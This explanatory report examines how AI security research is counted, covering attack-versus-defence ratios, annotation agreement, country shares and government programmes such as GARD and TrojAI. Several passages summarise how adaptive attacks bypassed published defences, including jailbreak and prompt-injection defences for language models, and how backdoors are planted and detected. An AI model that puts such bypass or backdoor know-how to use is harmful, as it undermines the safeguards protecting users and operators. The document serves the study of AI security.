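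The definition is the most likely explanation. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety, reliability together with truthfulness and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class covered work on the most advanced AI systems and on systems that pursue the wrong goals. "Adversarial robustness" was one of its subdivisions, but it included only papers that the language model had first classed as safety research. A typical 2019 paper on fooling an image classifier was about neither subject and would more naturally have gone under reliability.

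The size of that subdivision supports this reading. It has 298 of the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026. Carlini's list grew by about 2,200 papers a year over most of that period, and it is unlikely that so few of them reached the field's three main conferences. The share of accepted papers that the count places under AI safety rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, but this rise cannot be read as a continuation of Adversa's curve, because the low starting figure leaves out most research on adversarial examples.

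## Sorting the papers into attacks, defences and targets

A yearly total of papers does not distinguish new attacks from new defences. To find out what the papers are about, someone has to label each one, which researchers call annotation. The results can vary widely with the labelling rules and the sample of papers, and published counts differ on whether researchers produce more attacks than defences.

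### How annotators label a paper

Careful annotators start with written rules. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues checked 72 conference papers on language models and security for nine common mistakes, such as not identifying the exact model version. Their team of 15 wrote guidelines, tried them on a few papers and refined them. Two reviewers then assessed each paper independently, discussed their disagreements and took the hardest cases to a larger group. The team recorded its initial and final decisions so it could see what the discussions had changed.

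The rules must also specify whether a paper can have more than one label. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper, for example, introduces a fast way to generate adversarial examples and tests adversarial training as a defence. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of more than 80 papers, allows two labels. It classes about 65 percent of the papers as attacks and 46 percent as defences, including 11 percent that are both. With one label per paper, there could be from 1.2 to 1.9 attack papers per defence paper, depending on how the annotators labelled the papers that are both.

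### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two people label the same papers independently, the share on which they agree gives some idea of how clear the rules are. But they would agree on some papers even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two people would reach by chance if each used the labels as often as they actually did. Suppose that two annotators sort 100 papers as follows (the numbers are invented):

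| | Second annotator: attack | Second annotator: defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: attack | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| First annotator: defence | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 papers. By chance, both would choose "attack" for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the papers and "defence" for 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent, so the expected agreement is 50 percent. This gives

kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

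*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) sets out the usual guidelines, under which values above 0.4 and up to 0.6 indicate moderate agreement, and values above 0.6 and up to 0.8 indicate substantial agreement. Yet the first annotator in the example finds as many attacks as defences, while the second finds 1.5 attacks per defence. Moderate agreement is therefore not enough to establish whether attacks or defences are more common when their numbers are close.

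Kappa is most useful when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators each class five of 100 papers as surveys but agree on only one of them. They still agree on 92 papers, because both class 91 as something other than surveys. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5 percent, so kappa is 0.16.

Researchers can check a program in the same way. For *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), two people and a language model labelled the same 96 papers. The study uses Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators. It also reports the raw agreement, because kappa tends to be low when the labels are very uneven in frequency.

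Agreement between annotators can't be measured when only one person labels the data. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), one person made the final decision on the labels of 1,200 security incidents and overruled the consensus of several models on 553 of them. The study's stated central limitation is its reliance on a single annotator, since nobody can tell how often a second person would have sided with the models.

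### What Adversa's percentages refer to

Adversa reports no agreement figure for its labels. It sorted papers, attacked applications and attacks separately, so its percentages are shares of different things.

| What Adversa sorted | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Type of paper | 49.0% attacks, 47.2% defences, 2.6% surveys, 1.2% tools | All 1,932 papers from 2010 to 2019 |
| Area of AI | 65% computer vision, 18% data analytics, 13% language and speech, 4% autonomy | Attacked applications |
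| Type of attack | 81.0% evasion, 6.8% poisoning, 3.5% membership inference, 8.7% others | Attack cases, of which there were over 1,000 |

Membership inference means finding out whether a model's training data included a particular record.

The shares of the four types of paper add up to exactly 100 percent, so each paper apparently received one label. There were about 947 attack papers and 912 defence papers. If the annotators had classed 18 of the attack papers as defences, defences would have outnumbered attacks, so Adversa's figures show a rough balance between the two. The inclusion rules also left out adversarial training for general robustness, which many annotators would call a defence.

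The figures of 65 percent for vision and 81 percent for evasion are not shares of the papers. A paper with attacks on both a face recognition system and a malware detector contains two attacked applications, and a paper on a new defence may contain none. The vision figure seems to be a share of attacked applications, since image classification alone makes up 43.4 percent of them.

Adversa's two breakdowns of attacks don't quite match. Three of its ten most common methods tamper with training data or the model itself, and together they make up 10.3 percent of attack cases. In a separate breakdown by category, all attacks of this kind make up only 9.5 percent. This may be because a paper with both a poisoning attack and a backdoor attack counts twice in the list of methods but once in its category.

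An independent count supports the figure for vision better than the figure for evasion. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviews all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63 percent used image data, but only 52 percent dealt with evasion. The evasion figures differ partly because this review counts papers instead of attack cases, and perhaps also because security researchers are more interested in other kinds of attack.

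### Zhang's count of attacks and defences

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, May 2026) reported a clearer lead for attacks. Zhang classified the works cited in 16 reviews that security researchers call "systematization of knowledge" (SoK) papers. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers per defence paper. The two counts were close until about 2015. Attacks moved ahead around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the time it takes for new papers to appear in reviews.

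Each paper received one label for its main contribution, based on its title and the review's description of it, with the abstract as a fallback. Surveys, benchmarks and papers without a clear main contribution went into a third group, which the ratio leaves out. Zhang does not report how many people did the labelling or how often they agreed. Some labels depend on point of view. Zhang counts techniques for hiding one's face from recognition systems as attacks, although the people who use them would probably call them protection.

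Zhang also collected counts from further surveys and reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defence for the 15 with a usable ratio. This average exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey has twice as many attacks as defences and another of the same size has half as many, their combined totals are equal, but the average of their ratios is (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25. The 15 also leave out a survey with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Adding up the papers in all 16 surveys for which Zhang lists both numbers gives 641 attacks and 442 defences, or 1.45 attacks per defence.

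### Does sampling through reviews explain the difference?

Adversa's ratio is only 1.04, and the sampling method may well explain why. A review cites papers relevant to its topic, so the choice of reviews affects the result. Zhang acknowledges this and lists the counts for each review, which lets readers test how large the effect is.

Before duplicates are removed, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. One review, on attacks that do not require access to a model's internals, contributes 172 attacks and five defences. Leaving it out lowers the ratio to 1.10. Another review, on defences with mathematical guarantees, contributes 162 defences and 19 attacks. Leaving out only this second review raises the ratio to 1.92. The ratio is a poor measure of the whole field because it depends so heavily on which reviews are included.

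The mix of topics also favours attacks. Six of the 16 reviews are about stealing models or extracting their training data. They cite 278 attack papers and 98 defence papers, or 2.8 attacks per defence. They supply more than a third of the attack citations, although such attacks made up only about 8 percent of the attacks Adversa recorded for the 2010s. The other ten reviews cite 1.09 attacks per defence, close to Adversa's ratio. One of those ten, a review of privacy protection, cites 31 defences and no attacks. Grouping it with the six raises the ratio for the remaining nine to 1.17.

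The ratio of attacks to defences also varies with where papers appeared. In Zhang's sample, security conferences and journals account for 189 attacks and 90 defences, or 2.1 attacks per defence. All other sources, including preprints, account for 455 attacks and 428 defences, or 1.06 attacks per defence. Adversa probably has relatively few papers from security conferences, because security researchers were slower than machine learning researchers to use arXiv. Its near balance between attacks and defences may therefore partly reflect its choice of source.

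Two counts help to separate these effects because they did not rely on citations. Apruzzese and colleagues classed 72 percent of their 88 papers as attacks and 28 percent as defences. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) identified more than 400 papers from three years at six leading conferences or journals. Around 74 percent of those from machine learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40 percent of those from computer vision venues.

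| Source | Papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|
| Adversa | arXiv, 2010–2019 | 1.04 |
| Zhang | Cited in 16 reviews, 2010–2025 | 1.24 |
| Zhang | The same, security venues only | 2.10 |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | Four security conferences, 2019–2021 | 2.6 |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Leading computer vision venues, about 2018–2021 | at most 1.5 |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Leading machine learning venues, about 2018–2021 | at most 0.35 |

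The last two figures are upper limits because some of the papers that are not about defences may not be about attacks either.

At security conferences, attacks lead by even more in the direct count than in Zhang's sample, so sampling through reviews did not create that lead. For the other venues, the sample seems to contain too few defences. Defences make up only 51 to 55 percent of Zhang's papers from the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and 6 to 18 percent of those from the three main vision conferences. Akhtar and colleagues found far higher shares for both groups, although the periods differ.

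Sampling through reviews explains much of the disagreement with Adversa, but probably not all of it, because Zhang's sample also extends six years later and includes 2021, when the gap was widest. Adversa does not break down its labels by year, so it cannot be used to check the claim that attacks moved ahead in 2016. The more reliable finding is that security conferences favour attacks and machine learning conferences favour defences.

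Zhang blames the imbalance on incentives. An attack paper needs to break only one system under one set of conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attacks without making the model less useful. One objection is that researchers must understand threats before they can defend against them, so a young field should produce more attacks. Zhang replies that the gap should then have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened. This reply depends on how reliable the sample is. Another objection is that companies need help using existing defences more than they need new ones. Zhang partly accepts this and says the field should reward such work too.

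### How published defences fared in later tests

Even a perfect count of defence papers would not show how well anyone can protect an AI system. A defence paper usually shows that a method withstood the attacks its authors tried. An attacker who knows about the defence may try something else, so the most informative test is an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat that specific defence.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted for 2018. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical guarantee. The paper's attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the better one still classified 47 percent of the altered images correctly on a standard set of small pictures, where an undefended model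 gets about 95 percent of unaltered images right.

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested 13 newer defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and circumvented all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Under attack, most of the defended models were no more accurate than comparable models without the defence. The team contacted the developers of every defence before publication, and all who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

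These 22 defences are equivalent to about 2 percent of the 912 defence papers that Adversa found for the 2010s. Tramèr and colleagues picked their 13 to illustrate different ideas, so those were not a random sample. Even a random sample of 13 would not prove that every defence fails. If one in five defences were sound, there would still be about a 5 percent chance (0.8^13) of picking 13 unsound ones.

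But all 22 had passed review at selective conferences, and there is little reason to expect better from papers that had not. Adversa warns against reading its near balance as a sign of safety and writes that there are "almost no efficient defenses". The number of defence papers is therefore a reasonable measure of the effort put into defence, but it shows very little about how well the defences work.

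### What researchers learned from the failures

A failed defence can still be useful if others learn from it how to test the next one properly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no papers proposing defences tested them against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks had defeated more than 50 defences from leading machine learning conferences, and that researchers responded with public leaderboards that test every model in the same way.

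Defences were tested more, but not always well. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, notes that ten of the 13 papers had included an adaptive attack of their own, yet the defences failed for much the same reasons as before. He had expected to find undeniable progress and ended up unsure whether there had been any. Part of the problem was that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received between 50 and 100 papers on defences at their latest editions at the time, and there were too few qualified reviewers to check them. Authors also had little reason to try hard to break their own defences, because success would have left them with nothing to publish.

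Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a defence only appears to work, and noted that the list might be incomplete. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that others had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. They showed that a defence can pass the checklist and still owe its apparent strength to the flaw the checklist was meant to detect.

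### The distance between papers and real attackers

Attack papers have a similar limitation, since a successful attack in a laboratory does not show that anyone uses it. Only 20 percent of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues read included experiments on real machine learning systems, which usually have several layers of protection. Facebook's spam defences, for example, look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behaviour before a model judges the content of a post. Fooling that model alone does not show that the spam would get through.

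To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial system that recognises phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because its classifications were uncertain. Two team members looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a logo. The team found no evidence that they had calculated their changes from the model's gradient, as researchers typically do, but could not rule this out.

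The analysts saw only pages that the system was uncertain about, so the sample would have missed any page that fooled the system completely. The study shows that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but it cannot show that sophisticated attacks are rare.

Incident reports are also weak evidence. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database contained more than 1,600 reports, but searches for "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning" returned only two and six results. People who report incidents may not use researchers' vocabulary, so both searches could have missed relevant cases. Still, many practitioners in industry gave adversarial attacks low priority or had never thought about them, according to the surveys and interviews from 2020 to 2022 that Apruzzese and colleagues summarise.

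### Defences for language models in 2025 and 2026

Research has since shifted towards language models, and the same problems have reappeared. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that progress was slow even on small changes to images and has become harder to measure. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes more judgement than checking whether a classifier mistook a cat for a dog. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, which makes mistakes of its own, so the results of an experiment now depend on annotation too.

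*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* predicted in February 2025 that outsiders were unlikely to break many language model defences, because testing them would cost too much. Eight months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) reported bypassing 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although most of the papers introducing those defences had reported success rates near zero.

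The gap between fixed and adaptive tests remained in 2026, but it was not always so large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two on a small language model, using the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. The average success rate was 21.7 percent with fixed attacks and 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. Research on backdoors has a related weakness. A 2025 review of backdoor defences, also titled *SoK*, found that despite the rapid growth of the literature, only a small fraction of the defences had been tested against recent attacks in the papers that introduced them.

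Defences that an expert can break may still stop many ordinary attacks. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages, detectors blocked many attempts that would otherwise have worked. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any improvement against the strongest attacks. Whether the average attack or the strongest matters more depends on the use. A spam filter is valuable if it stops most spam, but someone trying to steal a company's secrets may need to succeed only once.

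Some of the more promising defences do not depend on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, a program can search a reply for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise harmful advice, so the result may not apply to jailbreaks.

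## Which countries and governments did the research

About three in five AI security papers from the 2010s had an author at an American institution, according to Adversa. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) puts the American share for 2019 to 2024 at 18 percent, behind China's. Some of this difference is real change, but much of it comes from how the two organisations chose papers and calculated shares.

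### Assigning a paper to a country

Both organisations assign papers to countries by the institutions that authors list, regardless of nationality. ETO's *Documentation* explains that a professor's articles count for the United States while she works in Texas and for Japan after she moves to Tokyo. Adversa used the location of an institution's headquarters unless the paper clearly identified a regional office. A researcher in Zurich who listed only "Google" would therefore have counted for the United States.

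There are two main ways to count a paper with authors in more than one country. Whole counting gives each country credit for a full paper. Fractional counting divides one credit among the countries, either equally or in proportion to their number of authors. If two authors work in Texas and one in Tokyo, whole counting gives the United States and Japan one paper each, while fractional counting by author gives the United States two thirds of a paper and Japan one third.

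A country's share can change considerably depending on how papers with authors from several countries are counted. In an invented example, 60 papers have only American authors, 20 have only Chinese authors, and 20 have both. Whole counting gives each country a full credit for every paper it contributed to, so the United States gets 80 credits and China gets 40, a total of 120 credits for 100 papers. The American share is 80% if its credits are divided by the number of papers, and 67% if they are divided by the total number of credits.

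| Method | United States | China | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting, share of papers | 80% | 40% | 120% |
| Whole counting, share of credits | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Fractional counting, equal split | 70% | 30% | 100% |

Whole counting measures how many papers a country took part in, while fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work it did. With whole counting, a country's total can grow simply because its researchers collaborate more with colleagues abroad.

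### The American lead in the 2010s

Adversa found contributions from 49 countries, with 47.0 percent from the United States, 13.5 percent from China, and 5.3 percent each from the United Kingdom and Germany. Ten other countries contributed at least 1 percent each, and the remaining 35 contributed 8.0 percent combined. Singapore had the most papers per million people, at 11.19, followed by Switzerland and Israel. The United States had 3.59 and China 0.24.

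A paper counted in full for every country involved, so Adversa used whole counting. Yet its shares add up to 99.7 percent, which means that they must be shares of credits. By Adversa's own figures, 77 percent of the papers came from one country, 20 percent from two and 3 percent from more than two. If the last group had three countries each, the average paper earned

0.77 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.26 credits.

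Multiplying Adversa's shares by 1.26 converts them to shares of papers. About 59 percent of the papers had an author at an American institution, and about 17 percent had one at a Chinese institution. The population figures give a similar American share. At 3.59 papers per million people, the United States, with a population of about 330 million, would have produced about 1,180 papers, or 61 percent of Adversa's 1,932.

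Adversa warned that the true number of Chinese papers was probably "significantly higher" than it could show, because of the language difference and China's "siloed research environment". It expected the same of research sponsored by the Chinese state. The size of the undercount is unknown. Adversa's figures imply about 1,140 American papers and 330 Chinese ones, so the American lead would disappear only if Adversa had missed about 800 Chinese papers, or two and a half times as many as it found.

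Chinese output was already growing faster than American output. In April 2021, Help Net Security reported Adversa's forecast that China could overtake the United States in the following years.

### China's lead from 2019 to 2024

ETO's 2026 post *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced a page on adversarial machine learning, with data on English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The table below combines ETO's figures for seven countries. The last column shows the share of each country's articles that ranked in the top 10% worldwide by citations for their year.

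| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Among the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 27% | 105% | 12% |
| United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% | 14% |
| India | 3,848 | 12% | 395% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4% | 23% | 16% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 3% | 89% | 20% |
| Germany | 905 | 3% | −13% | 15% |
| Singapore | 641 | 2% | 119% | 22% |

The countries' shares imply a worldwide total of about 33,000 articles. Dividing China's 8,984 articles by its 27% share gives about 33,300, and the same calculation gives about 33,700 from the American figures and 32,100 from the Indian ones. The results differ because ETO rounds its percentages, and only a total between about 32,800 and 33,500 fits all three countries. As a check, the Chinese and American shares of the most-cited articles imply that there are about 3,340 articles in that group, close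 to a tenth of 33,000.

American articles average 43.3 citations, compared with 25.9 for Chinese ones. This comparison favours the United States because older articles have had more time to collect citations, and a larger share of China's output is recent. A few famous papers can also greatly raise an average. ETO selects the most-cited tenth of articles separately for each year, which removes the advantage of age. By that measure, the American lead is small, at 14 percent to 12 percent.

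Nine of the ten institutions with the most articles are Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 545. The other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The United States ranks second among countries but has no university in the top ten, presumably because its research is spread over more institutions.

### How ETO probably identified the articles

ETO draws on a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles from arXiv, OpenAlex and three other sources. It has built special classifiers for some subjects, such as cybersecurity and AI safety, but does not list adversarial machine learning among them. ETO therefore most likely identified the articles on that subject with its general method for assigning topics, which Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) describe in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*.

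This method starts with the Wikipedia page on a topic and the works that the page cites. A language model turns their text into a vector, a list of 250 numbers that represents what the text is about. It does the same with the title and abstract of each article. A program then compares the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|).

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each article gets the three highest-scoring topics within the broader fields that suit it best.

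ETO assigns each article its highest-ranking topics, with no minimum score. It could therefore place a paper on generative adversarial networks under adversarial machine learning because no other topic on the list fits better. ETO says its method is reliable in the aggregate but sometimes gives questionable results for individual articles.

The list of companies suggests that the count covers a wide range of research. State Grid Corporation of China, which runs most of the country's electricity network, has 36 articles, while the chip maker Nvidia has 32. Nvidia's articles have an average of 239 citations. This may be because they include its well-known work on producing artificial faces with generative networks, but this is a guess.

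### Why the two sets of shares are not comparable

Adversa's 47 percent is a share of credits and ETO's 18 percent is a share of articles, so the two should not be compared directly. Measured as a share of articles, Adversa's figure is 59 percent, which makes the gap wider.

The difference in years cannot explain most of this gap. If each country's output changed by a constant number of articles each year, ETO's figures imply about 1,060 American articles and 980 Chinese ones in 2019, a year that both organisations covered. For the two countries to be almost level that year in Adversa's collection, all of its roughly 330 Chinese papers would have to date from 2019, along with no more than 330 of the American ones. Nearly nine in ten of its papers from 2010 to 2018 would then need an American author, which is hard to believe.

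The choice of sources probably matters more, since ETO covers journals and conferences as well as arXiv, while Adversa used only arXiv. ETO's definition also seems broader. ETO's estimate of American output for 2019 alone slightly exceeds the 1,002 papers Adversa found worldwide.

Both sources miss Chinese work. ETO leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, partly because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. It also lacks some authors' affiliations. Articles with no known country still count towards the world total, which lowers the shares of the countries where those authors worked.

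Growth within ETO's own series is a better guide to what changed. Its data for the latest two years may be incomplete, so American output may not have fallen. But other countries' data have the same problem, so it is unlikely to explain why China's output doubled while American output stayed roughly flat. Assuming the same steady change, India would have published about 1,070 articles in 2024 and the United States about 960. Paracha and Arshad, who used Scopus, also found that China and the United States published the most.

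### What Adversa measured about governments

In its comparison of two years with two decades, Adversa credits the research to governments as well as academia and industry. It says most researchers worked at academic and industrial laboratories, but it does not report how many papers came from each group, so it gives no figures to support its claim that government research grew.

Adversa listed government initiatives on two timelines. The first has 24 national AI strategies and similar documents from 2016 to 2019. The second has six entries on secure and trusted AI, all from 2019. Only one entry covers research programmes, the American TrojAI and SAILS. The other five are ethical principles, guidelines and policy recommendations from the United States, the European Union, Australia and China.

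The longer timeline contains at least one mistake. Its entry for China, *Artificial Intelligence: Implications for China*, is a discussion paper by the consulting firm McKinsey, although Adversa says it left out commercial work. China's government published its national AI plan in July 2017, three months later.

Government strategies show that officials were paying attention, but they are not research output, and a government can issue warnings without funding any experiments. For example, *Part I* of the report by NSCAI, a US commission on AI and national security, names "adversarial AI" as one of five threats. The term covers manipulating, evading, poisoning, stealing and biasing AI systems.

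### How to count government research

None of the main counts shows how many AI security papers had government authors or government funding. ETO's collection labels organisations as education, company, nonprofit, government or unknown, so someone with access to it could count how many of the 33,000 articles had at least one author at a government organisation.

The labels would need checking. Sandia National Laboratories belongs to the US government, but a contractor runs it. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory works largely for the government. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution that does academic research, and its 545 articles alone could noticeably change the result. A careful study would give one figure for government agencies alone and another that includes such laboratories and academies.

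NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences is an example of joint work. The UK AI Security Institute lists the 2025 edition among its own research, and the company Robust Intelligence says it co-wrote an update. Whole counting would credit such a document to both the United States and the United Kingdom, and to both government and industry.

A program could count funded papers by searching their acknowledgements for agency names and grant numbers, and people could check a sample. This requires the full text, which ETO gets from only two of its five sources. The method would count papers rather than money, so a small grant for one student would count as much as a contract that paid for an entire project. The share of funded papers would also mean little without a comparison with machine learning as a whole, because governments pay for much university research on every subject.

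No such count could include classified work. ETO warns that military and commercial research may never be published, or even written up, and it cannot estimate how much there is. CSET's *Hacking AI* considers how the United States could attack other countries' machine learning systems, although it concludes that the drawbacks often outweigh the benefits. An agency would have good reason to keep such an attack secret, whereas publishing research on defences can attract help from outsiders. A count of public papers would therefore probably make government research look more defensive than it is. The count could also fall in years when research was growing, if agencies classified more of it.

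### Early work at the Army Research Laboratory

Government scientists took part in research on attacking deep networks before the boom. In November 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues posted *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* on arXiv. Their attack computes which input features most influence a network's output and changes only those. It made a network misclassify handwritten digits as a digit the attackers chose 97 percent of the time, after changing about 4 percent of the pixels on average.

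One of the six authors, Ananthram Swami, worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which also sponsored the research. In the same month, Swami and four others posted a paper on a defence called defensive distillation. If Adversa included both papers, an army scientist co-wrote two of the 20 it counted for 2015.

An arXiv count can miss other government work from this period, because national laboratories such as Sandia publish many of their results as technical reports, which don't have to appear on arXiv.

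### DARPA's GARD programme

The first large American programmes came later. On 6 February 2019, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) illustrated the danger with an altered stop sign that a model classified as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. Existing defences dealt with attacks their designers had specified in advance, and GARD was to develop defences that worked more broadly.

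In its call for proposals for *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA expected to make several awards in one technical area and a single award in another. Intel (2020) announced in April that it would lead one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, and described the project as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. The whole programme must have cost considerably more, since Intel's description covers only one team.

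GARD produced public tools as well as papers. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed in which researchers can try their defences against known attacks and change the conditions to see whether the results hold. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that GARD helped improve. The testbed makes experiments easier to repeat, but surviving known attacks is weaker evidence that a defence works than surviving an adaptive attack.

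By March 2024, near the end of Intel's four-year project, DARPA had given defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The office could then apply the tools to military systems, but the transfer does not show how well they work there.

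### IARPA's TrojAI and SAILS

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, presented its TrojAI programme to potential contractors on 26 February 2019. The programme dealt with backdoors, or Trojans. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

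*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives its history and results. The programme began in 2020 and at first aimed to detect backdoors in finished models, because organisations often use models built by others without seeing the training data. An extension in 2022 added more kinds of AI and the removal of backdoors. Four contractors led the research teams. NIST, Sandia and two other laboratories tested the detectors on models that the teams had not seen, and NIST published the scores on a leaderboard.

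The teams developed two main ways to detect backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model, but it is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably produces the bad behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but it was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.

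Trigger inversion also found patterns that nobody had planted. For instance, a model may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate backdoor. This makes it harder to tell a sabotaged model from a badly trained one. Reese and colleagues also report that nobody has solved the problem of removing a backdoor completely without harming the model, and that the usual detection methods are not feasible for today's large language models.

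TrojAI's manager told SIGNAL Media that the programme's teams had produced a little over 150 publications. If all were among ETO's 33,000 articles, they would make up about 0.5 percent. The programme may have had more influence through its public datasets, because outside researchers also used them. The contractors finished in December 2024, and the final report is dated 23 January 2026.

TrojAI also shows that the country a paper is counted under may not be the country that paid for it. One of the contractors was Arm, a chip designer based in Cambridge, England. Under Adversa's rule, a paper by Arm's researchers would count for the United Kingdom unless it named an American office, even though American intelligence funds paid for the work.

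IARPA started Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS) at the same time as TrojAI. SAILS was about privacy attacks, which were a small part of the field in the 2010s. TrojAI is much better documented.

### Standards and guidance

NIST's main contribution has been its standard vocabulary. NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence* describes an early version, the draft report NISTIR 8269. Robust Intelligence says that a later edition still covered only predictive AI, such as classifiers, before an update added generative models. NIST published the 2025 edition on 24 March. A taxonomy organises existing research, so it tends to follow a field's growth.

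The EU's voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019 asked developers to protect their systems against attacks, including data poisoning. The EU's AI Act of 2024 legally requires protection against data poisoning and adversarial examples in high-risk systems. Neither document is a research programme, though the legal requirement may well increase demand for research on defences.

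In January 2021 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and its German counterpart, the DFG, which both fund university research, brought together senior researchers and officials to identify gaps in research on machine learning and cybersecurity. The group drafted a roadmap and discussed it with other academics that May, according to DFG and NSF's *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document*. By then the yearly number of papers had passed 1,500.

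### Could government money have caused the rise?

The programmes of 2019 came too late to have caused the boom. The table lists the main government steps beside Adversa's yearly count.

| Date | Government step | Papers that year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Army Research Laboratory scientist co-writes two papers | 20 |
| October 2016 | First US strategic plan for AI research | 56 |
| March to October 2017 | Strategies in Canada, Japan, Singapore and elsewhere | 218 |
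| February 2019 | Announcement of GARD, TrojAI and SAILS | 1,002 |
| 2020 | TrojAI and Intel's GARD project begin | over 1,500 |

Researchers had posted 930 papers by the end of 2018, before DARPA and IARPA announced their programmes. The programmes can hardly explain the output of 2019 either, because proposals for TrojAI were due on 25 July 2019 and the work began in 2020. Growth was slower in 2019 than in 2018, though some researchers may have started projects early in the hope of winning a contract.

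The programmes were also small compared with the field. TrojAI produced 150 publications over about five years, or about 30 a year, whereas the field's yearly count rose by 399 papers in 2018 alone. By ETO's figures, American output was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2019, although GARD and TrojAI were active for most of that time. The figures show no sign of a surge, though output might have fallen further without the programmes.

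Government funding was probably more a response to the growth of this research than a cause of it. DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks on machine learning as a "rapidly proliferating field of research" and gives this as part of the reason for the programme.

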